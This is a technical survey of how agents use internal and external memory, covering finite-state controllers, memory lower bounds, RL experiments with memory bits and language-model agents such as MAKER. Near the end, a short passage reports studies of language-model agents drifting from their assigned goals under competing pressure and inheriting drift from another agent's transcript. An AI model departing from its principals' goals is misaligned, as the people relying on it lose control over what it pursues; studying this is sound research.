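An agent with a fixed amount of internal memory is often described as a finite-state controller. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) defines one by a finite set of memory nodes, a starting node, and two rules. The first gives the probability of each action, given the current node and observation. The second gives the probability of each next node, given the current node, the observation and the action. A controller with one node is a memoryless policy.

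When the agent writes and moves in the same step and can set its cells freely, external memory and finite-state controllers are equivalent. A controller becomes an external-memory policy if each setting of the cells stands for a node. The agent reads the node from the cells, draws an action by the controller's first rule, and writes the next node by the second. Conversely, a memoryless policy on (o, m) gives each pair (a, w) a probability, which equals the probability of a times the probability of w given a. These two factors are the controller's two rules. In both conversions, the policy and the controller assign the same probability to each sequence of observations and actions.

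With k bits, the agent can therefore imitate any controller with up to 2ᵏ nodes, and a controller with n nodes needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ bits. The cart's bit corresponds to a two-node controller, with one node for each direction of travel.

The number of nodes a controller needs depends on how the controller is defined. In *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012), the action depends only on the node, and the latest observation affects the action only by determining which node comes next. Under that definition, even the memoryless policy for the cart with a visible load needs two nodes, because it uses two different actions.

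More memory also makes the search for a good policy harder. Junges and colleagues treat the probabilities in the two rules as unknowns, and the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of nodes, so each extra bit of memory roughly quadruples the number of unknowns. *My Brain is Full* points out that the best achievable value cannot fall as memory grows, but an algorithm may not find the better policy.

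### Windows and counters

The simplest use of memory is to keep the last few observations. For the cart, one previous observation is enough, because a cart at M has just come from U or L. On a track with five locations, the cart could rock back and forth between two middle locations indefinitely, so no fixed number of recent observations would always show whether it has a load. A single bit, written only at the two ends, would still show this. *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) makes the same distinction in general terms: a policy that uses only recent history has finite memory, but a policy with finite memory may depend on events arbitrarily far back.

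Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, object to windows because they store the most recent observations, which may not be the most useful ones. The two unreliable levers show how much this can matter. One lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. Suppose each observation shows whether the last pull gave a reward. A reward is evidence that the lever the agent just pulled is the better one, and no reward is evidence for the other lever. This evidence points to the better lever 80% of the time, whichever lever the agent pulls.

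With k bits, the agent could record which lever each of the last k pulls favoured and follow the majority, using the latest pull to break ties. Or it could use the bits as a counter with 2ᵏ settings that goes up by one when the evidence favours the right lever and down by one when it favours the left, without going past either end. The agent pulls the right lever when the counter is in its upper half.

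| Bits | Average payoff with a window | Average payoff with a counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 0.798 |
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.79998 to 0.8 |

With one bit, both methods become the rule "repeat after a payoff, otherwise switch". With three bits, the counter comes close to the 0.8 that an agent with unlimited memory approaches. No counter of this kind reaches 0.8, because a run of bad luck will sometimes push it into the wrong half.

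The window does poorly here because it discards old evidence that is as useful as new evidence. If the levers often swapped places, old evidence would soon be misleading, and a short window would lose much less by discarding it. Suematsu and Hayashi defend short-term memory because it needs less computation than learning and solving a full model, but they accept that long-term memory is essential in some environments.

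### Lower bounds on memory

Kutay and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what an agent loses by having only B bits. They consider situations where different beliefs require different actions and every wrong action loses at least some amount η. If such situations are common, and the agent can't distinguish the beliefs using B bits and the current observation, some loss is unavoidable.

In one of their examples, the agent tracks an object that moves at random around a ring of K places, and earns 1 whenever it names the right place. With probability q the sensor shows the object's place, and otherwise only how far it has just moved. The first reading always shows the place. If 2ᴮ divides K, the smallest possible loss is exactly

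(γ(1 − q) / (1 − γ)) × (1 − 2ᴮ/K)

With eight places, γ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, an agent with enough memory is always right and gets a value of 10. An agent with no memory gets 7.09 less than that, one bit reduces the loss to 6.08, two bits reduce it to 4.05, and three bits eliminate it. The third bit therefore adds 4.05 to the value, more than the 3.04 added by the first two together.

A two-bit agent can reach this bound by storing the remainder when the place number is divided by 4. It can update the remainder from the distance moved, and it then has to guess between only two places.

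Ivanov (2025) shows in *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory* that merging all histories with the same future does not always give the smallest sufficient memory. In his example, an agent sees five binary signals and must then report whether at least three of them were 1. Counting the 1s and stopping at 3 takes four memory states. Merging by future takes at least five, because histories of different lengths have different futures. The counter is smaller even though it separates some histories that have the same future, such as 0000 and 0001, neither of which can reach three.

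### Why no general bound exists

With discounting, an agent with enough finite memory can always get within any chosen margin of the best value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can follow an optimal policy for H steps, keeping a full record, and then act arbitrarily. By the planning-horizon bound, this reduces the value by less than 0.01 when γ = 0.9 and H = 66. A full record of 66 steps of the cart would take about 171 bits, though the agent needs only one bit to control the cart optimally.

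This argument fails for average reward, because the first H steps have no effect on a long-run average. *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* nevertheless proves that every finite POMDP has a finite-memory policy within any chosen margin of the best average. Yu and Bertsekas proved a similar result, assuming that the best average cost is the same from every start.

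But nobody can compute in general how large the memory has to be. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy does better than a given threshold. The result covers discounted, undiscounted and average reward.

No formula can take any POMDP and threshold and return a number N such that, if any policy beats the threshold, some controller with N nodes does. For a fixed N, an algorithm can check whether such a controller exists by solving a finite set of polynomial inequalities, so the formula would make the original question decidable, which it is not. With discounting, trying controllers with one node, then two, and so on would eventually find one that beats the threshold if any policy does, but there is no general rule for when to give up.

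Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximation problems. For discounted reward, the 66-step argument still gives a bound for any fixed margin. For average reward, finite memory is enough for any margin, but no formula can give the required size for every POMDP.

Junges and colleagues note that exact optimality can even require infinite memory for some goals of reaching a target while avoiding bad states.

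Bounds do exist for some restricted problems. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) shows that if some finite-memory policy achieves a goal with probability 1 in an environment with n states, then 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ × dⁿ memory states are enough, where d depends on the goal. Storing the memory state takes 2n + n log₂ d bits, which grows in proportion to n for a given goal.

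### Predicting and generating

A memory can hold enough information to give a good answer now but be too small to keep up to date. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, study this difference for a known source that emits symbols according to a hidden state, where any hidden state can follow any other. A memory needs only on the order of log(1/ε) bits to answer every question about the future, at any distance, to within an error of ε. It stores a rounded belief about the hidden state, and the effect of each rounding error fades as new symbols arrive.

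Generating a sequence can take more memory. Suppose a program starts from a fixed memory state, emits one symbol at a time, and updates its memory only from the symbols it has emitted. With K memory states, it has at most K different probability distributions for the next symbol. It therefore makes a small error at nearly every step, and these errors add up. For sources with two hidden states, Feng and Meng prove that keeping the total error over T symbols below ε takes on the order of log(T/ε) bits. Going from a thousand symbols to a million raises log₂(T/ε) by about 10.

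The extra memory is unnecessary if the program can keep a random choice private. It can then draw one hidden state from its rounded belief and simulate the source from there, so it uses that belief only once. The extra memory is also unnecessary if the allowed error is a fixed amount per symbol instead of a fixed total.

Feng and Meng find a similar gap for counts over a moving window. Writing down how many of the last 1,000 bits were ones takes 10 bits. But to update the count, the agent must subtract the bit leaving the window, so it must also know what that bit was. For a source in which each bit is a noisy copy of the one n steps earlier, keeping the mean squared error of the count at E² takes on the order of n/(1 + E²) + log n bits of memory, as long as E² is well below the count's variance. An agent that had to limit its departures from U over the last n moves would have the same problem,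 because it would have to know when each earlier departure leaves the window.

### What the cells must do

The agent must be able to change a memory cell's setting and see that setting later, when it needs it. Until then, the cell must keep the setting without anything else overwriting it. The next table shows what happens to the cart if something goes wrong with the bit before the cart reaches M and the agent keeps following its one-bit rule.

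| What happens to the bit before each visit to M | Value from U |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.12 |
| It flips one time in ten | 1.89 |
| Something sets it to 0 or 1 at random | 0.96 |
| It always fades to 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the bit always fades, so the agent goes right at M every time and the cart shuttles between M and L without ever delivering. If the agent ignored the bit and tossed a coin at M, it would get 0.96. A policy that relies on a record can therefore do worse than a memoryless policy designed to work without one.

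Gradual fading can be less harmful. Martin and colleagues trained agents to find a goal on a grid where each agent left a trail that slowly faded. The environment had no special memory cells, and the agents got no reward for using the trail. Even so, a simple learner with 256 adjustable weights per action did at least as well with the trail as a larger learner without one.

The agent must also be able to see the cell wherever its decision depends on the cell's contents. The chalk mark works at M because the cart needs it only there. The same mark at U would be useless if the cart couldn't see it from M.

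If the agent can't change a cell, the cell can't record what happened during the run. An arrow painted at M looks the same whether or not the cart has a load. Martin and colleagues nevertheless count fixed paths as external memory, because a visible path to the goal also reduced the number of weights their agents needed. But a path that is the same in every run only replaces knowledge of the map that the agent would otherwise have to store in its parameters. It doesn't provide what the cart lacks, which is a record of what it has done so far. Some of the simpler learners needed fewer weights even when the path was random, or when it headed towards the goal and then veered off. For the neural-network learners, the random path reduced the number of weights in one comparison, but the path that veered off did not.

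Something outside the agent can overwrite its memory, as when two carts share one bit, and so can the agent itself. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent has to reach a cookie while an invisible force pulls it down. It can turn the force off by pressing a button, and it has one bit to record that it has done so. Nothing stops it from writing "off" before it has pressed the button. It would then head straight for the cookie with the force still on, and 90% of its attempts to move up would take it down instead. Limiting the memory to observations that have occurred prevents this false record, but it gives the agent less freedom in what to store.

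## Experiments with agents that learn to use external memory

A person worked out the rules for the cart's memory bit, but an agent that learns from rewards has to find such rules for itself. The bit brings no benefit until the agent both writes to it consistently and acts on what it reads. A memory that could support an optimal policy may therefore still be hard to learn to use.

### One bit and two algorithms

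In 1999, Peshkin and colleagues gave learning agents one memory bit, which took a time step to set or clear. They compared two algorithms. Both store a number Q(x, u) for each observation x (including the bit) and action u, and choose actions at random, favoring those with higher numbers.

The first algorithm, SARSA(λ), treats Q(x, u) as an estimate of the return. With λ = 0, it moves the estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next observation and action. With λ = 1, it updates the estimate after the trial ends, using the rewards that actually followed. The second algorithm, VAPS ("value and policy search"), was developed by Leemon Baird and Andrew Moore. It can combine value estimation with direct policy search, in proportions set by a parameter β. On the harder tasks, SARSA worked best with λ = 1, and VAPS needed β at or very near 1, which means almost pure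 policy search. So both algorithms did best on these tasks when they made little or no use of one-step estimates.

Both algorithms easily learned the track with three locations. On a track with five, Peshkin and colleagues ran each algorithm 50 times for 1,000 trials. A trial ended when the cart got back with its load, or after four times the optimal number of steps, with a penalty of 1. The shortest possible trial takes nine steps, eight moves and one write. Most runs of both algorithms reached nine steps and stayed there, although a few later got worse.

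The algorithms came apart when the track had a second loading place and the agent received a penalty for loading at the wrong one. VAPS(1) consistently learned a nearly optimal policy and SARSA(1) did not. Even an agent with a good policy sometimes explores and picks up the wrong load. SARSA(1) then lowers its estimate for every action in the trial, including all the correct ones. VAPS(1) changes each table entry in proportion to

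N(x, u) − E[N(x, u)]

where N(x, u) is the number of times the agent took action u at observation x in that trial, and E[N(x, u)] is the number expected under its current policy. Suppose the agent chooses correctly 95% of the time at each of two observations, and in one trial it is right at the first and wrong at the second. The difference is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for the correct choice and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for the mistake, so the mistake gets 19 times as much of the blame. Peshkin and colleagues had designed this task to bring out such a difference, so it shows that SARSA(1) can fail and not how often it does.

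### Continuous cells and a teacher

In *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States*, Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues (2015) used memory cells that can each hold any number. At each step, a neural network chose a movement and an amount to add to each cell. In one task, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to put a peg into one of two holes. The network received the position of the correct hole only at the first time step, when the arm could not yet move.

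Reward-weighted regression, which learns from rewards alone, found no effective policy for the arm. On a simpler task, traveling to a target and then returning to the start, it succeeded from only one of four starting positions. Zhang and colleagues point out that overall task performance is the only guidance such a method gets about what to store.

They solved the problem by adding teachers, simple controllers that each saw the full state and learned to do the task from one starting condition. The teachers chose the contents of the cells as well as the movements. The network then learned to imitate the teachers using only the observations and the cells. A penalty kept the teachers close to what the network could reproduce, which pushed the teachers towards cell contents the network could use. Trained this way, the network succeeded in every condition of all three tasks.

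The teachers alone did not account for this success. A network without cells, trained by the same method, always moved the arm toward the same hole. An LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent neural network that passes an internal state from each step to the next and learns what to keep in it, also had teachers but failed. It moved the arm to a point between the holes. The teachers needed the full state during training, which is often unavailable outside a laboratory.

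In the third task, the arm had to fit plates and bottles into horizontal or vertical slots. The network without cells managed three of the four combinations. Zhang and colleagues noticed that such networks can store information about earlier events in small differences in the arm's joint angles and speeds.

### A clock made of eye movements

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, studied a clearer case of an agent storing information in its own position. Their agent looked at a simulated screen and could only move its gaze. Two cues flashed 10 to 100 frames (0.17 to 1.67 seconds) apart, and the agent then had to wait equally long before looking at a target. The correct moment to look depended on an interval that had already passed and that nothing on the screen displayed.

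A network without recurrent memory still learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately than an LSTM. It also did worse on intervals not seen in training. After the first cue, its gaze moved along a regular path. At the second cue, the gaze switched to another path, which reached the target after about the right delay. The gaze travelled further during longer first intervals, so its position at the second cue indicated how much time had passed. The LSTM agent kept its gaze nearly still during the first interval and tracked time with its internal state.

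Deverett and colleagues call the first strategy "autostigmergy" because the agent leaves a signal for itself in its surroundings. They gave the agent no memory cells and did not reward it for moving its gaze this way. Their evidence is the recorded gaze paths of trained agents. Moving the gaze partway through a trial would have tested more directly whether the agent relied on gaze position.

The strategy also depended on the length of the training segments. With segments of 10 steps instead of 100, the network without recurrent memory did much worse, but the LSTM did not. Most of the intervals were longer than 10 steps, so a 10-step segment could rarely connect an early gaze movement with the reward it later made possible.

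### How false records mislead one-step estimates

Toro Icarte and colleagues returned to external memory in 2020 to find out why agents had trouble learning to use memory bits. One of their test environments, which they call the gravity domain, was the cookie task described earlier, in which an agent can record that it has switched off an invisible force before it has done so. Neither of the two algorithms they first tried could solve it consistently with one bit of memory.

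One of these was Q-learning, which moves its estimate for an action towards the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next observation. This goes wrong in the cart example. Suppose the load is hidden and the agent already follows the correct one-bit rule, and so estimates 2.36 for "M, bit 0" and 2.91 for "M, bit 1". At U, it considers going right while writing 1, which falsely records a load.

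| Action at U | One-step estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Go right, write 0 | 0.9 × 2.36 = 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Go right, write 1 | 0.9 × 2.91 = 2.62 | 0.81 × 2.12 = 1.72 |

The false record would waste two moves, because the cart would turn back at M and reach U empty. It looks better to the agent because the estimate for "M, bit 1" comes from visits with a real load. If the agent adopts the false record, its visits to "M, bit 1" no longer lead to reward and the estimate falls. Correct recording then looks better again, the estimate recovers, and the agent can repeat the mistake.

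Toro Icarte and colleagues observed this kind of instability in what they call the recall task. Every state looks the same, and the agent earns 1 if it takes actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Its memory can hold one past action. The best policy takes and stores action 1, then takes and stores action 2, and takes action 3 when memory holds action 2. An agent that starts by taking and storing action 2 will then take action 3 and earn nothing. But its one-step estimate for that start is γ, because memory holds action 2, as it does one move before success. The estimate for the correct start is γ². With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments, the estimates are 0.95 for the wrong start and about 0.90 for the correct one. Q-learning kept switching between the best policy and one that earned nothing.

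The record in the recall task is true, since the agent did take action 2, but it omits that action 1 never happened. Preventing false records therefore does not remove every misleading estimate. Using more of the actual rewards helps. In the gravity domain, an algorithm that added up 20 steps of reward before relying on an estimate did far better than the same algorithm with five. A larger memory also helped, because fewer different situations shared the same memory contents.

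### Storing only what happened

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed two kinds of memory that store only what the agent has observed or done. An "O" memory is a list of k past observations. At each step, the agent either adds its current observation, which pushes out the oldest entry when the list is full, or leaves the list unchanged. An "OA" memory stores the action along with the observation. In both, the agent has only two write options, compared with 2ᵏ for a memory of k bits. Unlike a sliding window, the list can keep an old observation for as long as the agent needs it.

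A list with one entry would be enough when the cart's load is hidden. If the agent stores its observation at U and L but not at M, the list always shows which end the cart visited last, however long the track is.

They compared these memories with bits, sliding windows and LSTMs in six environments, with 30 runs of each method. All the agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. In two environments where long, identical-looking hallways connect several rooms, agents with O or OA memories learned to solve the tasks, while the LSTMs did no better than random policies. In two grid environments designed to test memory, agents with O or OA memories learned good policies in every run, but about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor ones. In two Atari games where the agent saw one frame at a time, the O memory did about as well as a sliding window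 in Pong and better than the LSTM in Seaquest, while the OA memory did poorly.

Training was usually faster too, because the algorithm did not have to trace the effects of an internal state back through earlier steps. The table gives training speed on ordinary processors relative to the LSTM, whose speed is set to 1.

| Environment | O memory | OA memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie (hallway) | 9.85 | 8.24 |
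| Keys (hallway) | 5.37 | 4.32 |
| RedBlueDoors (grid) | 2.18 | 2.48 |
| MemoryS7 (grid) | 2.80 | 2.40 |
| Pong | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Seaquest | 1.06 | 0.21 |

On graphics processors, the O memory trained 1.71 to 2.94 times as fast as the LSTM. The OA memory was again slower than the LSTM in both Atari games, which Toro Icarte and colleagues found surprising and did not explain.

### Learning can settle on a worse policy

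Accurate value estimates solve only part of the problem. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove this with a task in which the agent takes two actions, each numbered from 0 to 3, and all states look the same. The table shows the reward for each pair of actions and the average reward for each action when the other is random.

| First action | Then 0 | Then 1 | Then 2 | Then 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
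| 0 | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average | −1.25 | 0.5 | −2.38 | 0.56 | |

The best policy takes action 0 and then action 2, for a reward of 1. Suppose a learner starts by choosing all its actions and memory writes at random, knows the exact value of every choice under its current policy, and repeatedly shifts that policy slightly towards the choices with the highest value. Memory initially carries no information about the first action, so action 1 looks best as the first action, action 3 looks best as the second, and action 2 looks terrible. The learner moves towards taking 1 and then 3, which earns 0.75, and every later step moves it further that way. To discover the better pair, it would have to write something distinctive after action 0 and take action 2 only when it read that record,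 but neither change looks worthwhile without the other.

The proof covers memories with any number of bits, although two bits are enough to support the best policy. It assumes a particular learning algorithm, published by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan in 1995, and a fixed way of breaking ties between equally good writes. Other learners may avoid getting stuck. In the experiments, an agent with five bits got stuck on this task, but one with a one-entry OA memory found the best policy. On another task, the one-entry OA memory also led to a worse policy than it could support, and a larger memory fixed the problem.

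### Stronger baselines

The LSTMs' poor results in 2020 may reflect poor tuning as much as the limits of LSTMs. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, revisited the common finding that general-purpose recurrent agents do worse than methods designed for particular kinds of hidden state. With careful choices of network and settings, their recurrent agent learned faster and reached better final results than earlier specialized methods in 18 of 21 environments. Toro Icarte and colleagues did try several settings for their LSTMs, but the networks still did no better than chance, so beating them does not show that written memory is better than a well-tuned recurrent network.

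Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) raise a related difficulty in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. In several simulated movement tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state scored higher than memoryless agents that saw all of it. An agent that sees the whole state has no use for memory, so memory can't explain that lead, which probably came from the type of network. Tao and colleagues recommend first checking that an otherwise identical agent does better when it sees more of the state. If it doesn't, an improvement from adding memory is hard to interpret.

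Other researchers have worked on the weak training signal. Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*, used a list much like the O memory and gave the agent an extra reward for storing rare observations. For a list with room for c observations, the extra reward is

β × (Σ (1 − P(o)) − c)

where the sum covers the stored observations, P(o) is how often observation o occurs, and β sets the strength. It is never positive, so the agent can't profit from putting off the goal to collect more of it. For a cart running its four-move cycle, M makes up half of the observations and each end a quarter. With one entry, the agent pays 0.5β per step while M is in the list, but only 0.25β while U or L is. This favours storing the ends, which is just what the cart needs. The method relies on rare observations being useful, however, and would also reward the agent for storing a rare but irrelevant one.

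*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses the error in one-step estimates as a training signal. The method estimates each value twice, from single steps and from complete returns. The two estimates always agree in an MDP, but in a broad class of environments with hidden state they disagree under almost every policy.

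In a cart whose load is hidden, the agent goes left or right at M with equal probability. Complete returns give the values found earlier, 0.96 at U and 1.41 at L. One-step estimates give 1.18 at both ends if the cart is loaded on half of its visits to M, since both ends lead to the same observation. The gap between the two methods shows that the agent's observations leave out relevant information. It would disappear if the agent also saw a bit that recorded the load.

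Allen and colleagues first trained small memories, which the agent could read and write, to reduce this gap between the two estimates, and found that the agents then learned better policies. They then added the gap to the training objective of a recurrent network. Over 30 runs in each of four large environments, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man, this network did better than the same kind of network trained without the added objective. In exceptional cases, the two estimates agree even though the agent needs memory. In the one such case they examined, adding a single bit of memory with random writing rules almost always revealed a gap.

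*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether agents can replace stored information that has gone out of date, using mazes and coloured-cube tasks. *The Act of Remembering* had already included tasks of this kind, such as one where a new cookie appears in a random room each time the agent presses a button. In the 2026 experiments, networks with learnable forget gates, which control how much of the old internal state to discard, did better than networks that cache past states or have rigidly structured memories. LSTMs have such gates, although they did badly in 2020.

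### Paths on the ground

Researchers designed a memory for most of these agents. Martin and colleagues asked in 2026 whether ordinary features of an environment could reduce the memory an agent needs. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a different observation earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page before closing a book, and seeing the folded page later guarantees that the reader once saw it unfolded.

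Their main theorem says that an artifact makes part of the history redundant. Let H be a history with m observations (m above 1), including an artifact and the earlier observation that it guarantees. Then there is a shorter history H′, with m − 1 observations, for which

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof removes the earlier observation from H. This loses no information because anyone who sees the artifact can work out what is missing, provided the artifact reveals both that the earlier observation occurred and when. The shorter history is therefore just as good for predicting the next observation.

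The definition of an artifact is very broad. If every run of an environment begins with the same view, then an agent that sees any other view must have seen the first one at the start. Almost everything the agent sees is then an artifact, even if no one left a trace.

In the experiments, an agent had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, starting from the same cell each time. Each cell had its own faint pattern of 8 by 8 pixels. The simplest learners estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels, using 16 to 576 weights per action. Martin and colleagues trained each size 30 times from different random starting weights and counted how often it reached the goal. They concluded that a learner had moved memory into the environment if it did significantly better with a path than a larger learner without one. The table shows average totals.

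| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path | Random path | Landmarks | Fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 146 | 193 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 3,900 | 2,368 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 8,292 | 7,657 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 8,102 | 7,475 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 9,005 | 8,509 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, a learner with 16 weights reached the goal more than three times as often as one with 64 weights and no path. This is the clearest result, but the experimenters drew that path, and it leads straight to the goal. The agent made the marks itself only in the fading-trail condition. In that condition, the test was significant only at 256 weights, where the learner averaged 7,599, compared with 6,434 for the 400-weight learner without a trail.

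Part of that lead arises because, oddly, the 400-weight learner without a trail did worse than the 256-weight learner without one, which averaged 6,842. The 256-weight learner with a trail beat the latter by 757, but the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 534 in that difference, so it would not pass the same test. At 400 weights, the trail clearly helped, but the learner with a trail still scored below the 576-weight learner without one.

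### Capacity and dependence on the past

The number of weights measures how much a learner can represent, which is different from how much its actions depend on the past. Martin and colleagues note that "memory" has several meanings in reinforcement learning, including dependence on the past, and say that they study the capacity of a value estimate. They argue that if reaching a goal takes a certain capacity, and a learner with less capacity reaches it when a path is visible, the environment must be supplying the rest.

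That is a reasonable use of the word, but the grid task does not require an agent to remember anything. A learner that sees the full image can identify its cell, and the best move from a cell is the same however the agent got there. By the theorem for MDPs, some memoryless policy is optimal even without a trail. The trail can make a good policy easier to learn or represent, but it can't raise the best achievable return.

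The smaller learners also see less, because Martin and colleagues reduced the number of weights by cropping the image. A learner with 16 weights sees only a 4-by-4 patch in the middle of its cell. About 10% of the pixels are black, so if they are scattered independently, around 31 of the 169 cells show a completely white patch and look the same. A path could help such a learner by distinguishing these cells, pointing to the goal or simplifying the values it has to represent. A trail of its own steps could also give it information about its past. The totals do not separate these effects.

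Martin and colleagues also compare their results with three conditions that philosophers have proposed for external memory: it should help with decisions, be open to change, and come with some process that selects what is relevant. They argue that the fading trail meets all three. They accept that the fixed paths are read-only, but suggest that reading may matter more than writing when an agent learns to navigate, in which case the conditions may need revising. They also note that their theory covers only artifacts that give complete certainty about the past, and that it leaves out records of past actions.

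They are right that the benefit was unintended. They also infer that the agents followed the paths, because otherwise the agents would have done no better with the paths than without them. But the landmarks, which were shapes such as circles and triangles with no route to follow, also raised the totals, which is evidence against this inference.

Martin and colleagues write that there had been no empirical evidence of reinforcement learning agents externalizing memory. That may be true of their measure, but the 2019 gaze experiment is better evidence that an agent can come to rely on traces of its own past without prompting. In that task, the correct action depends on the interval that has just passed, and a network with no internal state could store that information only outside itself.

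## Language-model planners that work without their history

A language model used as an agent keeps no internal state between calls. In each call, it reads a prompt and writes a reply. Its weights don't change while it works, so the probabilities of its possible replies depend only on the prompt. The model is therefore a memoryless policy, with the prompt as its observation.

Whether the agent as a whole remembers anything depends on what goes into the model's next prompt. Usually, a program around the model, called a harness, carries out the model's chosen action, such as a web search, and adds the action and its result to a transcript. The model then rereads the whole transcript before it acts again. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, describe this as the standard design and cite ReAct, a 2023 method in which a model alternates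 between reasoning and acting.

A complete transcript records everything the agent has observed and done, but it gets long. Chittepu and colleagues measured its growth in BabyAI, a game in which an agent looks for objects in a grid of rooms. The prompt grew by 48.5 tokens (words or parts of words) per step and reached about 27,500 tokens at the 576-step limit. Every model also has a context window, which limits how much text it can read in one call.

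Access to more of the past can't lower the value of the best possible policy, but a particular policy, such as a language model, can do worse when it has more to read.

### Errors and drift in the transcript

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a task that needs almost no planning. At each turn, the model looks up a number in a dictionary and adds it to a running sum. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because the model made more errors once the transcript contained some, an effect known as self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports this effect in Qwen3 models of every size tested, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but not when the models reasoned at length before answering.

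Keeping only the most recent turns in the harness also helped Gemma3 12B work correctly for longer, while majority voting helped very little. A short window works for this task because the next addition needs only the latest total, but it would fail for the cart on a track with five locations.

An agent can also lose track of its goal. *Technical Report* (2025) measured goal drift in agents over more than 100,000 tokens of context, while competing goals put pressure on the original one. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long run under this pressure, though some kept to their goal much better than others. The evaluation found evidence that drift occurs partly because agents become more likely to continue earlier patterns as the context grows.

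More recent agents resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents in a simulated stock market had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund, and they mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when the experimenters gave them a transcript in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift, so it can pass from one agent to another through text alone.

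### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that removes the transcript entirely. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. Earlier in 2025, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution failed beyond five or six disks. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, and asked it for one move per call.

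Each prompt contains the rules with a short worked example, a strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement of the disks. The strategy has two parts:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

The calls therefore do receive one piece of history, the previous move, and the strategy can't work without it. With two disks, for example, the small disk goes to the middle peg, the large disk goes to the third peg, and the small disk follows. The small disk is on the middle peg both before and after the large disk moves, and the strategy uses the previous move to tell which disk to move next.

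In principle, a memoryless policy could choose each move from the current arrangement alone, as the theorem about MDPs leads us to expect. The shortest solution never repeats an arrangement, so the policy could list the right move for each one. That list would have over a million entries, whereas the strategy can be stated in two sentences and needs one bit of history.

The model also writes the arrangement that results from its move. A program copies the move and the new arrangement into the next prompt. The program checks the format, including whether each disk appears exactly once, but it doesn't check the arrangement against a real board. If the model wrote a wrong arrangement in a valid format, all later calls would start from it as if it were correct.

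MAKER guards against this by voting. It sends the same prompt repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other, and two answers count as the same only if both the move and the arrangement match. Suppose each call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. For p above 1/2, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

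If this probability is the same for each of s moves and errors are independent, the chance of making no error in the whole run is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The next table uses p = 0.999, close to the accuracy that Meyerson and colleagues report for short replies.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
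| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of 3 votes. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

The formula depends on errors being independent. The model answered 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and got none of them wrong both times. But in the full run, one move needed 18 votes. In two of the published wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and put disk 13 on disk 14. The two answers gave different arrangements, so they did not count as votes for the same answer. MAKER also discarded replies with formatting errors or more than 750 tokens, since long replies were wrong about 10% of the time.

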